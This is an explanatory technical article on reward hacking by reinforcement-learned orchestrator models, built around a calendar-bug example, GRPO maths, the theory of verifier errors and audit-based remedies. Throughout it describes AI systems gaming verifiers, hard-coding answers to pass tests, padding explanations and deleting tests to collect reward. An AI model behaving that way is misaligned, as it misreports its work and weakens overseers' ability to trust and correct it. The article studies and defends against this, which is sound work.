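# Reward hacking by agent orchestrators trained on verifier rewards, and how it can become sabotage

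## What is trained and what the verifier rewards

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises a machine-learning model's training reward without serving the intended task. It arises in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The procedure uses only the score, so problems that the score doesn't reflect can go undetected during training.

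An orchestrator is a language model that divides a task, assigns the parts to other models, called workers, combines their results and decides when to stop. Developers have trained orchestrators by reinforcement learning since at least 2025, and two companies, Sakana AI in Japan and Moonshot AI in China, now sell access to them. The reward often comes from a verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects the submitted result. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If the verifier accepts some wrong results, the orchestrator is rewarded for them and can learn to produce more. If its workers can access the verifier's files, the orchestrator may also learn to change the verifier.

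No published experiment appears to follow an orchestrator from training on repeatable checks to sabotaging its verifier. The evidence comes from related cases: single-agent and multi-agent training runs, and studies of models that act on beliefs about what their grader rewards.

### A bug and a test suite

For example, an online shop might use software that calculates delivery dates. The software assumes that February always has 28 days, so it crashes on any order placed on 29 February. The shop gives the bug to an orchestrator, which assigns one worker to find the cause, another to write a patch and a third to review it, and then submits the patch. The verifier is the shop's test suite, a set of small programs that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. One test covers the reported crash by checking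 that an order placed on 29 February 2024 with five days' delivery gets a delivery date of 5 March.

The shop wants correct dates, but the reward measures whether the tests pass. A patch that returns 5 March for every order placed on 29 February, whatever the delivery time, passes. A patch that treats every year as a leap year also passes, as long as no test includes a delivery period that runs past the end of February in an ordinary year. For an order placed on 26 February 2023 with five days' delivery, that patch gives 2 March instead of the correct date, 3 March. Both patches are accepted errors, meaning results that the verifier accepts although they fail the intended task. They get the same test result, even though the first looks like cheating and the second like an honest mistake.

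### The five decisions

A survey by Zhang (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, splits an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to spawn workers, who to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models acting as orchestrators, treats spawning, or starting a worker, as one of the actions the orchestrator can take at each step. To spawn a worker, the orchestrator specifies a role, the model that will play it, the tools it may use and the text it starts from. The orchestrator can also work without a team, which is often a good option. In pilot experiments for *MAS-Orchestra*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) found that using several agents together often helped little, even on hard competition mathematics. One model may well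 be enough for the delivery bug.

The choice of worker matters because models are good at different things. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes how the orchestrator Fugu handled Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Fugu relied on GPT-5.5 and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 at critical points in debugging.

Communication covers how the orchestrator words its instructions and who may read whose work. The wording probably matters more for reward hacking. An orchestrator could naturally tell a worker to "find out why 29 February fails and repair it" or to "make the failing test pass", and these instructions can lead to different patches. In Sakana AI's larger model, Fugu-Ultra, workers within a plan can't read each other's work unless the orchestrator grants access. Without that separation, the other workers tend to follow the approach of whichever worker acts first.

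The orchestrator must then combine the workers' results. If two workers return different patches, for example, it must pick one, merge them or send both to a reviewer. Gao and colleagues compared ten models as orchestrators and found that this ability was often the hardest to stabilise. The models consistently scored lower on combining results than on dividing the task and assigning the parts, though a language model gave those scores.

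The decision to stop has had the least attention. Among the 84 works in the survey as of 4 May 2026, Zhang found none that explicitly trained it. Systems ran to a fixed limit or halted when an outside signal marked the answer as right. The gap was perhaps slightly narrower, since *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) had already trained a version of its orchestrator that could look at the first answer and then either write a new plan or return the answer unchanged. Since the survey, *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has added a separate controller, trained after the orchestrator, which compares the reward partway through a run with the reward at full length. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (October 2026), the orchestrator chooses in every round between creating another worker and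 submitting. The decision to stop matters for reward hacking because an orchestrator with access to the tests can stop at the first patch that passes, even if the patch is wrong.

### From task to verdict to update

The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. An orchestrator's actions are pieces of text, each of which can be a plan, an instruction to a worker or a submission. A training step starts with a task, such as the delivery bug. The policy makes several attempts at it, which differ because the policy draws its text at random according to those probabilities. Workers carry out each attempt, and the verifier accepts or rejects each result. A formula turns these verdicts into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each attempt did than the others. The update then raises the probability of the text the policy wrote in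 attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest.

Training usually updates only the orchestrator's parameters. It leaves the workers' parameters unchanged, or "frozen", and treats their replies like the output of any other tool.

A common formula for the advantage comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each attempt against the average of its group:

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

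Suppose the orchestrator makes eight attempts at the delivery bug. Two produce a correct calendar, and two produce wrong patches that the verifier accepts, one with 5 March written into the code and one with the 29-day February. The other four produce wrong patches that fail a test. The rewards are four ones and four zeros, so the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. An accepted attempt gets (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and a rejected one gets −1.

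| Attempts | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the tests had caught the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct patches | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| 2 accepted errors | 1 | +1 | −0.58 |
| 4 rejected patches | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

The hacked share (the fraction of accepted results that are accepted errors) is one half in this group, and half of the upward push goes to plans that led to wrong patches. The last column shows the values for a test suite with no gap, where the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. With that suite, the update would have pushed the two accepted errors down along with the other failures. The correct attempts would also have gained more, +1.73 instead of +1, because accepted errors raise the average against which correct attempts are measured.

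If all eight attempts in a group get the same verdict, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. This is true even when all eight attempts are wrong and the verifier accepted them, in which case the training log shows a perfect score.

GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and optionally penalises the policy for drifting from the model it started as. Neither mechanism measures whether a patch is correct.

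### Orchestrators that developers have trained

The Conductor, by Nielsen and colleagues, is a 7-billion-parameter model that directs much larger worker models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It started from a Qwen2.5 checkpoint. For each question it writes three lists of equal length: the subtasks in plain language, the number identifying the worker assigned to each, and the earlier answers that each worker may read. For a programming puzzle about counting subarrays, it assigned one worker to devise an efficient algorithm and another to implement it in Python with access to the first worker's answer. A plan has at most five steps, and the output of the last step becomes the final answer.

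The Conductor's reward is 0 if a program cannot read the three lists, 0.5 if it can but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer matches the known solution. The half point only separates wrong answers from unreadable lists. In a group where all the lists are readable, it doesn't change the advantages. For example, four rewards of 1 and four of 0.5 have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if wrong answers earned 0.

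Training used 960 problems and 200 GRPO updates, without GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The Conductor then scored 83.9% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, where its best worker, GPT-5, scored 82.9%, and 87.5% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8%. Early in training, its plans contained sound subtasks but no checking. By the end, it was assigning planners and having workers verify and refine each other's answers. The reward has no term for planning or checking, so these habits presumably spread because they got more answers accepted. A habit that got more answers accepted without making more of them correct would have spread the same way.

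MAS-Orchestra (Ke et al.) uses GRPO to train an orchestrator that lays out the entire team in one step. The orchestrator calls one function to create agents and another to connect them, and a fixed program turns those calls into a running system. The workers are black boxes to the orchestrator, which has their names and settings but gets no partial results. The reward is 1 if the final answer equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise, though on some tasks the answers to sub-tasks count too.

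An orchestrator can learn to hack results it never sees, because GRPO needs only each plan and its verdict. If "make the failing test pass" leads to accepted patches more often than "find out why 29 February fails", training makes the first instruction more likely, even if the orchestrator has never read a patch.

Moonshot AI's Agent Swarm works at a much larger scale, and its orchestrator creates workers as it goes. According to Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the workers are frozen copies of earlier checkpoints of the policy, and only the orchestrator learns. Kimi Team chose this design because the final result is weak evidence of how well each worker did, since some workers can do badly when the final answer is correct and many can do well when it is wrong. The reward is the outcome of the task plus two temporary bonuses related to parallel work. Since the outcome term covers the quality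 of a solution as well as its success, Agent Swarm is a less pure case of RLVR than the other two.

According to company figures that Zhang collects, Kimi K2.5 ran up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Since the release of K2.6 in April 2026, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* has offered up to 300 sub-agents and about 4,000 steps; the service now runs on Kimi K3. These figures describe the system in use and do not establish that anyone trained an orchestrator with 300 workers in the loop. Zhang treats them with the same caution.

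The newer systems mostly follow this pattern. Fugu-Ultra, from June 2026, is a scaled-up Conductor with the same reward, again trained by GRPO without the drift penalty. Its workers include Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The smaller Fugu, which picks one worker per turn, is in some ways closer to the delivery bug. Part of its training used multi-turn tasks from coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex, with a reward of 1 if the task was complete at the end and 0 if not. For that stage, Sakana AI replaced GRPO with an evolutionary search, which tries many slightly altered copies of the model's trainable parameters and builds the next version from those with the highest average reward. This search doesn't compute advantages, but it has the same weakness, because a copy ranks higher when the verifier accepts more of its errors.

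*E³-Orch* (August 2026) also updates only the orchestrator, and rewards low cost and well-formed plans alongside performance. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* adds feedback from the workers to the final verdict. *DynaFlow* (2026) instead trains the main agent to imitate examples from a teacher model. The first stage keeps examples with correct final answers, and in the second a language model judges which are good enough to keep. Training without a reward does not remove the problem, because if the check on final answers misses errors, they get into the examples and the agent learns to imitate them.

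### Repeatable does not mean correct

A deterministic verifier always gives the same verdict on the same input. The main alternative is a learned judge, typically another language model that reads the result and scores it. Developers have good reason to prefer a deterministic check where one exists, because running a test suite usually costs far less than having a large model read every patch. A deterministic check also suits GRPO, which computes advantages by comparing attempts within a group. If a judge scores the same patch differently on two readings, the difference adds noise to those advantages.

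The more serious objection to judges is that the policy can learn to exploit them. Zhang describes policies that pad their messages when a judge scores each one. When the judge comes from the same model family as the policy, the two can drift together until the reward carries no information. CriticLean, one of the few remedies in the survey, trains the critic against a deterministic verifier, the proof checker Lean.

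Judges have the clear advantage that they can detect problems in the code that tests miss. A competent model reading the first bad patch would probably detect the hard-coded date, which no test in the shop's suite can do. For tasks with no reference answer and no tests, a judge may be the only available verifier.

A deterministic verifier can be wrong every time. The shop's test suite accepts the 29-day February on every run. This consistency can make a gap worse in training, because a wrong patch that gets past an erratic judge one time in three receives a third of the reward on average, while one that gets past the test suite receives all of it. Some test suites are not repeatable. For example, a test that reads today's date may give a different result tomorrow.

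Training updates the orchestrator's planning based on the verifier's score for the workers' patch. The orchestrator's reward is not deterministic even if the verifier is, because the workers also sample their text at random. The same plan can lead to a correct patch on one attempt and an incorrect patch that the verifier accepts on the next.

So far the orchestrator has only exploited a gap in the tests, but with workers that can edit files it could also change the tests themselves. Reward hacking is the general term for raising the trained reward in ways that do not serve the intended task, such as writing 5 March into the patch. Reward tampering is changing the verifier, its inputs or the recorded reward instead of the submitted result, as when a worker deletes the 29 February test. Sabotage is action that makes a system or its oversight work worse or, in the strict sense, only action taken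 for that purpose. A worker that deletes the test only to collect the reward has therefore damaged the shop's oversight without committing sabotage in the strict sense.

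## Why reward can rise while correctness falls

In the delivery-bug example, correct patches and accepted errors got the same advantage, +1, but one can still become more common faster than the other. Accepted errors can replace correct patches over many updates, and then the average reward keeps rising while fewer patches work. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens to a single model trained against a fixed verifier. Their work is mostly mathematical, backed by simulations and an experiment with one small language model.

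### Acceptance and the hacked share

The analysis uses two numbers. Acceptance, p, is the probability that the verifier accepts a result. With a reward of 1 or 0, it is also the average reward. The other number is q, the hacked share of accepted results. Together they give the probability of a correct result:

correctness = p × (1 − q)

Training pushes p up, but the reward carries no information about q. Suppose p starts at 0.5 and q at 0.3, so that correctness is 0.35. If training raises p to 0.8 and q to 0.6, correctness slips to 0.32, although the average reward has gone up by more than half. If q had reached only 0.5, correctness would have risen to 0.40. Correctness therefore falls only if the hacked share grows fast enough, and Moya and colleagues give the exact condition:

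p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted results are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more results.

This condition builds on an older definition from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which calls a proxy reward hackable if one policy can earn more proxy reward than another but less true reward. In the paper's example, a robot should clean three rooms, each worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the true values are 1 and 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among the robot's fixed cleaning plans.

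That second proxy is safe only because the robot has a short list of plans. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Their second theorem was that other unhackable proxies always exist for finite sets of policies, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by adding a technical condition on how the policies differ. A language model can shift its probabilities by tiny amounts, so the first theorem is probably the better guide to RLVR.

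A hackable reward may still do no harm if training never moves from the better policy to the worse one. The inequality by Moya and colleagues tests for this move, since it holds at some moment exactly when training passes through such a pair. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a stricter test, under which reward hacking occurs only when the trained policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. A run whose correctness climbs from 30% to 60% and then drops to 50% counts as hacking under the inequality but not under the stricter test. Both a drop during training and a drop below the starting level matter when judging a run.

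### What makes the hacked share grow

Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier, the prompts and the standard of correctness stay fixed, and that the verifier never rejects a correct result. They also assume that training follows an exact gradient flow, meaning that the parameters move smoothly in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, without sampling noise. A real GRPO run violates the gradient-flow assumption at every step, and many test suites reject some correct results.

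Every possible result then belongs to one of three groups: correct results, accepted errors and rejected results. For each group, there is a direction in which to move the policy's parameters so that the group becomes more likely as fast as possible. Call these directions s_correct, s_error and s_rejected. The hacked share grows whenever the sum of two terms is positive:

leakage = (s_error − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected)

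hack bias = q × ‖s_error − s_correct‖²

The dot stands for a product that is positive when two directions roughly agree and negative when they oppose, and the double bars stand for length. Multiplying the sum by p(1 − p) gives the rate of change of the log-odds, log(q ÷ (1 − q)), which rises and falls with q. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero when the verifier accepts or rejects nearly everything, much as a GRPO group with identical verdicts gives the policy no training signal.

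Hack bias arises because accepted errors also earn reward, so they influence the update in proportion to their share. It is never negative, and it reinforces itself because a larger hacked share produces a larger hack bias as long as the directions stay the same.

Correctness-to-hack leakage ("leakage" for short) depends on the rejected results. Suppose that in the delivery-bug example the hard-coded date is a one-line edit, the correct patches change ten lines and the rejected patches rewrite fifty. An update that favours correct patches over rejected ones then favours short edits, and the hard-coded date is the shortest. Leakage is positive here, so learning to do the task better also teaches the policy to cheat. If the rejected patches were mostly one-line edits with the wrong date, the same update would favour longer edits. Leakage would then be negative and would discourage the accepted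 errors.

The same algebra should apply to an orchestrator with frozen workers, although Moya and colleagues did not test one. The three directions depend only on the orchestrator's own text, so they describe the plans that tend to lead to each kind of result. If correct patches and accepted errors come from similar plans, s_error and s_correct are nearly the same, both terms are close to zero, and training barely changes the hacked share. The share changes when the plans differ, for instance when "make the failing test pass" leads to hard-coded dates and "find out why 29 February fails" doesn't.

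### From the simplest case to shared features

In the simplest case, the policy chooses between just three results, one from each group. Each has its own adjustable score, or logit, and a softmax turns the three logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Leakage is then always −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the log-odds of accepted errors against correct results change at the rate

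p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

The figures below are a calculation from this formula, with acceptance at 0.5.

| Hacked share q | Leakage | Hack bias | Rate of change of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.05 |

Each accepted result's logit rises in proportion to its own probability, so accepted errors become more likely relative to correct results only when they make up more than half of what the verifier accepts. The eight attempts in the delivery-bug group had p = 0.5 and q = 0.5. If those counts matched the policy's true probabilities, the hacked share would be exactly at this threshold.

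Even when the hacked share is above one half, correctness may not fall immediately. With an acceptance rate of p = 0.5 and a hacked share of q = 0.6, the probability of a correct result still rises at a rate of 0.032, because the policy is moving so much probability away from rejected results. At the same hacked share, correctness starts to fall only when acceptance passes about 92%. By then rejected results have little probability left to lose, so accepted errors gain further probability from correct results. In a case like this, the early part of a run can look healthy on every measure, including true correctness.

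Real policies share parameters across kinds of result instead of having a separate logit for each, so an update prompted by one result also changes the probability of similar ones. Moya and colleagues simulated this with eight prompts, each with 48 possible results described by four numerical features. The policy learned one weight per feature. The first feature averaged 1 for correct results and accepted errors, and 0 for rejected results. The second averaged −1 for correct results, +1 for accepted errors, and μ for rejected results, where μ varied between experiments.

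At the start of training, leakage in this set-up is −2(1 + μ) and hack bias is 4q. With μ = −0.5, leakage is −1, as in the simplest case, but hack bias is twice as large, so the hacked share grows if it starts above 0.25. With μ = −1.5, leakage is +1 and the share grows from any starting point. With μ = 0.5, the share grows only if it starts above 0.75. Because the threshold depends on μ, the value of one half can't be treated as a safety margin for a real system.

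The simulations matched these thresholds. When acceptance started at two thirds and μ at −0.5, correctness rose throughout for an initial hacked share of 0.1, rose and later fell for a share of 0.3, and fell from the start for a share of 0.5. With the share held at 0.3, changing only μ could bring on the decline early or prevent it. Two runs with the same acceptance and hacked share can therefore end differently because their *rejected* results differ. Replacing the fixed features with a small neural network gave the same pattern across the three starting shares.

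### Random, systematic and natural errors

In earlier theoretical work, *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) modelled a verifier that makes random mistakes and found that wrong answers die out as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A deterministic verifier doesn't fit that model well, because its errors are not random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, notes that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

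*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of different verifier errors by planting them in a verifier for arithmetic problems and training models with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters. Random errors slowed training but left final performance about the same. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of mostly correct working, and their true performance levelled off below that of models trained without the planted errors. When the accepted word was "python", the models wrote Python-like code and made up its output, and their correctness fell to near zero.

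The two words were equally easy to insert but came with different behaviour. Before training, Egashira and colleagues measured whether outputs containing a trigger phrase were more or less correct than average. Common phrases that went with wrong answers led to collapse, while rare ones with the same association faded during training. This fits the analysis by Moya and colleagues, where the outcome for accepted errors depends on how common they are and which other behaviour changes with them.

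However, errors that a verifier accepts do not always become more common during training. Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on programming tasks and rewarded them for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task. Many programs passed these tests but failed a much larger set of extra tests, and about half of the main model's programs in this group were confirmed bugs. Over 400 GRPO steps, the proportion of programs that passed only the original tests stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third. A parallel run rewarded by the extra tests did only 0.2 percentage points better on new tasks.

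The wrong programs in Zhang's study looked like honest attempts. In the largest group, all 55 programs were different, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Such errors probably share little that distinguishes them from correct programs, so s_error and s_correct lie close together and training has nothing to amplify. The 29-day February is one such error. A hard-coded date is much more likely to spread, because the same trick works on many tasks. Small models trained for 400 steps may also be too weak to find such tricks, so Zhang's result is better evidence about honest mistakes than about reward hacking in general.

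### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general to tell from the training data whether correctness is falling while reward rises. This holds even if the data include every prompt, result and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, as long as they contain no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts.

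Their argument compares two cases. In the first, every patch the shop's tests accept is correct, and in the second, some accepted patches are wrong. Training uses only the tests' verdicts, so with the same random draws it produces an identical record in both cases.

- **Detection.** An alarm based on the record goes off just as often when there are no accepted errors as when there are some. Its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.
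- **Identification.** Knowing that errors exist doesn't help to find them. Take any labelling of the accepted results as correct or wrong, and swap all the labels. The record is the same, so whatever a monitor concludes about a given patch is wrong under one of the two labellings. Its probability of error is at least one half in one of the cases.
- **Selective control.** No adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct results. Under the swapped labels, the update that removed errors is an update that removed correct results.

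*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar swap. It defines a "corrupt reward" problem as one with a true reward, an observed reward and a corruption function that turns the first into the second, depending on the situation. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. If any corruption is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes is false, because every world has a mirror-image world with the same observations and the opposite true rewards. Everitt and colleagues concluded that no agent's worst-case loss can be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

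The limits apply to ordinary safeguards such as GRPO's optional penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty restricts how much the probability of an accepted error can change. If the average drift, measured as KL divergence, is 0.02, that probability can differ from the original model's by at most 0.1. But the penalty doesn't favour a decrease over an increase, and if the policy has improved during training, the penalty pulls it back towards its old errors.

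These proofs rule out a guarantee that holds for every conceivable standard of correctness, including absurd ones under which 5 March is the right delivery date for every order. A person who knows how calendars work, or a competent language model, can reject those absurd standards by reading the patch, and so can still catch reward hacking. But that knowledge has to come from outside the verifier, because no reward curve, however detailed, contains it.

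### Correcting the update with audits

An audit uses a source independent of the verifier to check whether a particular result is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate which change to the parameters would reduce the chance of errors that the verifier accepts, and they add that change to the ordinary update. Correct results depend on the same parameters, so this change can make them less likely too.

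The proposed remedy, projected audit correction, first removes the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient, the direction in which acceptance grows fastest. The rest has no immediate effect on acceptance. Since every accepted result is either correct or an error, any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors must go to accepted correct results.

The three-result softmax shows the effect. The table gives the rates of change at p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, calculated from the paper's formulas with a correction strength of 3.

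| Update | Accepted errors | Correct results | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward only | +0.063 | +0.032 | +0.095 |
| With unprojected correction | −0.148 | +0.054 | −0.094 |
| With projected correction | −0.022 | +0.117 | +0.095 |

The unprojected correction cuts errors faster, but it moves most of the probability it removes to rejected results. The projected correction keeps acceptance growing at the original rate and more than triples the growth of correct results. If the projected correction's strength is below about 2.2 in this example, accepted errors still grow, but more slowly.

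If audits cover every accepted error the policy can produce, and the correction stays strong as the policy changes, the hacked share is formally guaranteed to stay under a ceiling that declines exponentially towards a fixed level. A stronger correction lowers that level, and a stronger push towards errors from the verifier's reward raises it. In practice, an auditor can check a random sample and weight each error found by one over the probability of checking it. If one case in four is audited, each error found counts four times. The estimate is right on average, but it gets noisier as audits get rarer, and a single update can move in the wrong direction.

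Moya and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair, so the right answer had twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and at least one mistake in the first ten, so copying the hint earned the full reward for a wrong answer. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers the verifier would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, using 16 answers per round. The results are averages over five runs, measured on new combinations of rules and digits.

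| Training | Accepted answers audited | Acceptance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | one quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | all | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | one quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

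Acceptance alone did not distinguish the failed run from the successful ones. The successful runs avoided that failure mainly because of audits, and doing a quarter of the audits worked nearly as well as doing all of them (about 72 per run instead of 293). Projection contributed less. It helped the model reach high correctness sooner, but the runs without it ended at least as high. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it.

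The experiment made reward hacking very easy, because the prompt supplied the wrong answer and fine-tuning had already taught the model to copy it. Before GRPO began, copied hints and other accepted errors made up 56% of accepted answers, which is above the threshold even in the simplest case. The experiment therefore shows that GRPO can amplify a common hack, but not that a model would discover the gap in the verifier by itself or that a rare hack would take over. The model was also tiny by current standards, and the audits were always right. A larger model might find several hacks, some hard for an auditor to recognise, and a correction based on the errors found might not reduce the others much.

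One outside experiment suggests that the projection may not work on larger models. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle in which it could pass the test by rewriting the target number in its own solution file. At the start, about a quarter of its attempts were hacks. The original projection rule ruined the policy in one step, so Li and colleagues adapted it to their optimiser. Hacks rose to 64.8% of attempts over the last ten of 40 steps with the adapted rule, but fell to 15.2% without projection.

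These figures come from one run of each kind, and the adapted rule no longer has the original guarantee. But the correction may have failed because the ordinary update still rewards every hack, and a correction that must leave the growth of acceptance unchanged can do little to oppose it. Li and colleagues got much better results when they used audits to change the reward itself. Several versions of that approach brought hacking below 1% with a similar number of audits.

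## Testing a verifier before training on it

Developers can't use the training record to find errors that the verifier accepts, so they have to look for them in other ways. This takes the least work before training, when fixing a gap in the verifier may require one more test instead of a new training run. The procedure below combines methods from several studies. None of those studies tested the whole sequence, or any part of it on an orchestrator with frozen workers.

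1. Write a set of results of known quality: some correct, some partly correct, and some wrong in different ways.
2. Score them all with the verifier.
3. Calculate how often the verifier ranks a worse result above a better one (the selection error), and whether its scores are too high or too low on average (the signed gap).
4. Fuzz the verifier, which means generating large numbers of odd or deliberately wrong results by program and looking for any that it accepts.
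5. Run a short training pilot and count the groups in which every attempt gets the same reward.
6. Decide whether to train, repair the verifier or replace it.

### Selection error and the signed gap

Selection error is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two results that differ in true worth, with tied scores counted as one half. A perfect verifier has a selection error of 0, and one that ignores quality has 0.5. The signed gap is the average of the verifier's score minus the true worth. It is positive for an optimistic verifier and negative for a pessimistic one.

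The shop's engineers might write five patches for the delivery bug and grade each from 0 to 1. The original test suite compares an error message word for word, so it rejects patch B.

| Patch | True worth | Original tests | Repaired tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct calendar | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: correct dates, reworded error message | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| C: 29-day February every year | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
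| D: 5 March for every order placed on 29 February | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| E: crashes on every order | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five patches make ten pairs. The original tests rank four pairs correctly (A over B, and A, C and D each over E), score four as ties, and get two backwards by accepting C and D but rejecting B. Counting each tie as half an error, the selection error is (4 × 0.5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.40. The average score is 0.60 and the average worth is 0.54, so the signed gap is +0.06, meaning the suite slightly overstates the patches' worth on average.

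Suppose the engineers add tests that catch C and D, and drop the check on wording. The selection error falls to 0.20 and the signed gap becomes −0.14. All the remaining error comes from ties, because a pass-or-fail verdict cannot rank two wrong patches or two good ones. If the shop considers any wrong date worthless, it should grade A and B as 1 and the rest as 0. Only six pairs then differ in worth, and the repaired tests rank all six correctly. The original tests would have a selection error of 0.58 on those pairs, worse than chance. The engineers therefore need to decide what counts as good before they look at the verdicts.

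Ranking matters because GRPO compares attempts within a group. A verifier that scores every result 0.2 too high leaves the advantages unchanged, but one that ranks a bad result above a good one pushes the policy the wrong way.

### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact one

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether these numbers predict what happens in training. They used access-control policies, which allow or block an AI agent's tool calls, because a program could compute the true worth of every result. Each decision depends on up to ten features, such as the user's role, the target domain and whether a message contains credentials. The features can combine in 124,416 ways. The researchers ran the policy on every combination, which let them list every minimal set of features that was enough to settle any given decision.

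The model had to explain a decision in two to four sentences. The true reward was high if the explanation cited the features that mattered and left out the others, with deductions for being too long or naming the wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven verifiers, each with one flaw, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every attempt, but its scores did not affect training.

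The model started with a true reward of 0.731. In the table, two figures in the last column come from two random seeds.

| Verifier | Fault | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | checks only whether the cited features are enough | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
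| Recall-only | ignores irrelevant features in the explanation | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Extraction noise, 15% | adds or drops cited features at random | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Language-model judge | uses a model to pick out the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Stale policy | lacks one of the policy's rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse taxonomy | cannot tell similar features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |

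These selection errors come from graded explanations from the kind of policy used in training. On an earlier set, the selection errors were 0.504 for the outcome-only verifier, 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier and 0.132 for the recall-only verifier. Selection error therefore depends on both the verifier and the set of graded results, and the set should resemble the training tasks.

The first of four patterns was padding, which appeared under the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers. Adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the model learned to cite almost all of them. The sufficiency verifier's score reached 0.940 on new cases while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features when three were enough to determine the decision. The explanations did not get longer, so a monitor that tracked length would have missed the change.

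With the outcome-only verifier, 137 of the 150 steps produced no update, because nearly every attempt named the right decision and all eight attempts in a group got the same reward. The true reward drifted down to 0.714. This verifier is the closest of the seven to ordinary RLVR, but the true reward in this experiment measures the reasons for the decision. A developer who cares only about the decision would find no fault in a verifier that checks it.

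Random noise weakened the training signal. The true reward ended at 0.821 with 5% noise, 0.678 with 15% and 0.641 with 30%. The last three verifiers in the table did little or no harm, because they mostly got the level of the scores wrong but kept the ranking. At the start of training, the judge gave an average score of 0.884 to explanations whose true average was 0.731, and Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the model to exploit it. The judge's low selection error suggested that the model would not, and the run ended level with the one that used the exact verifier, though they did only one such run with the judge.

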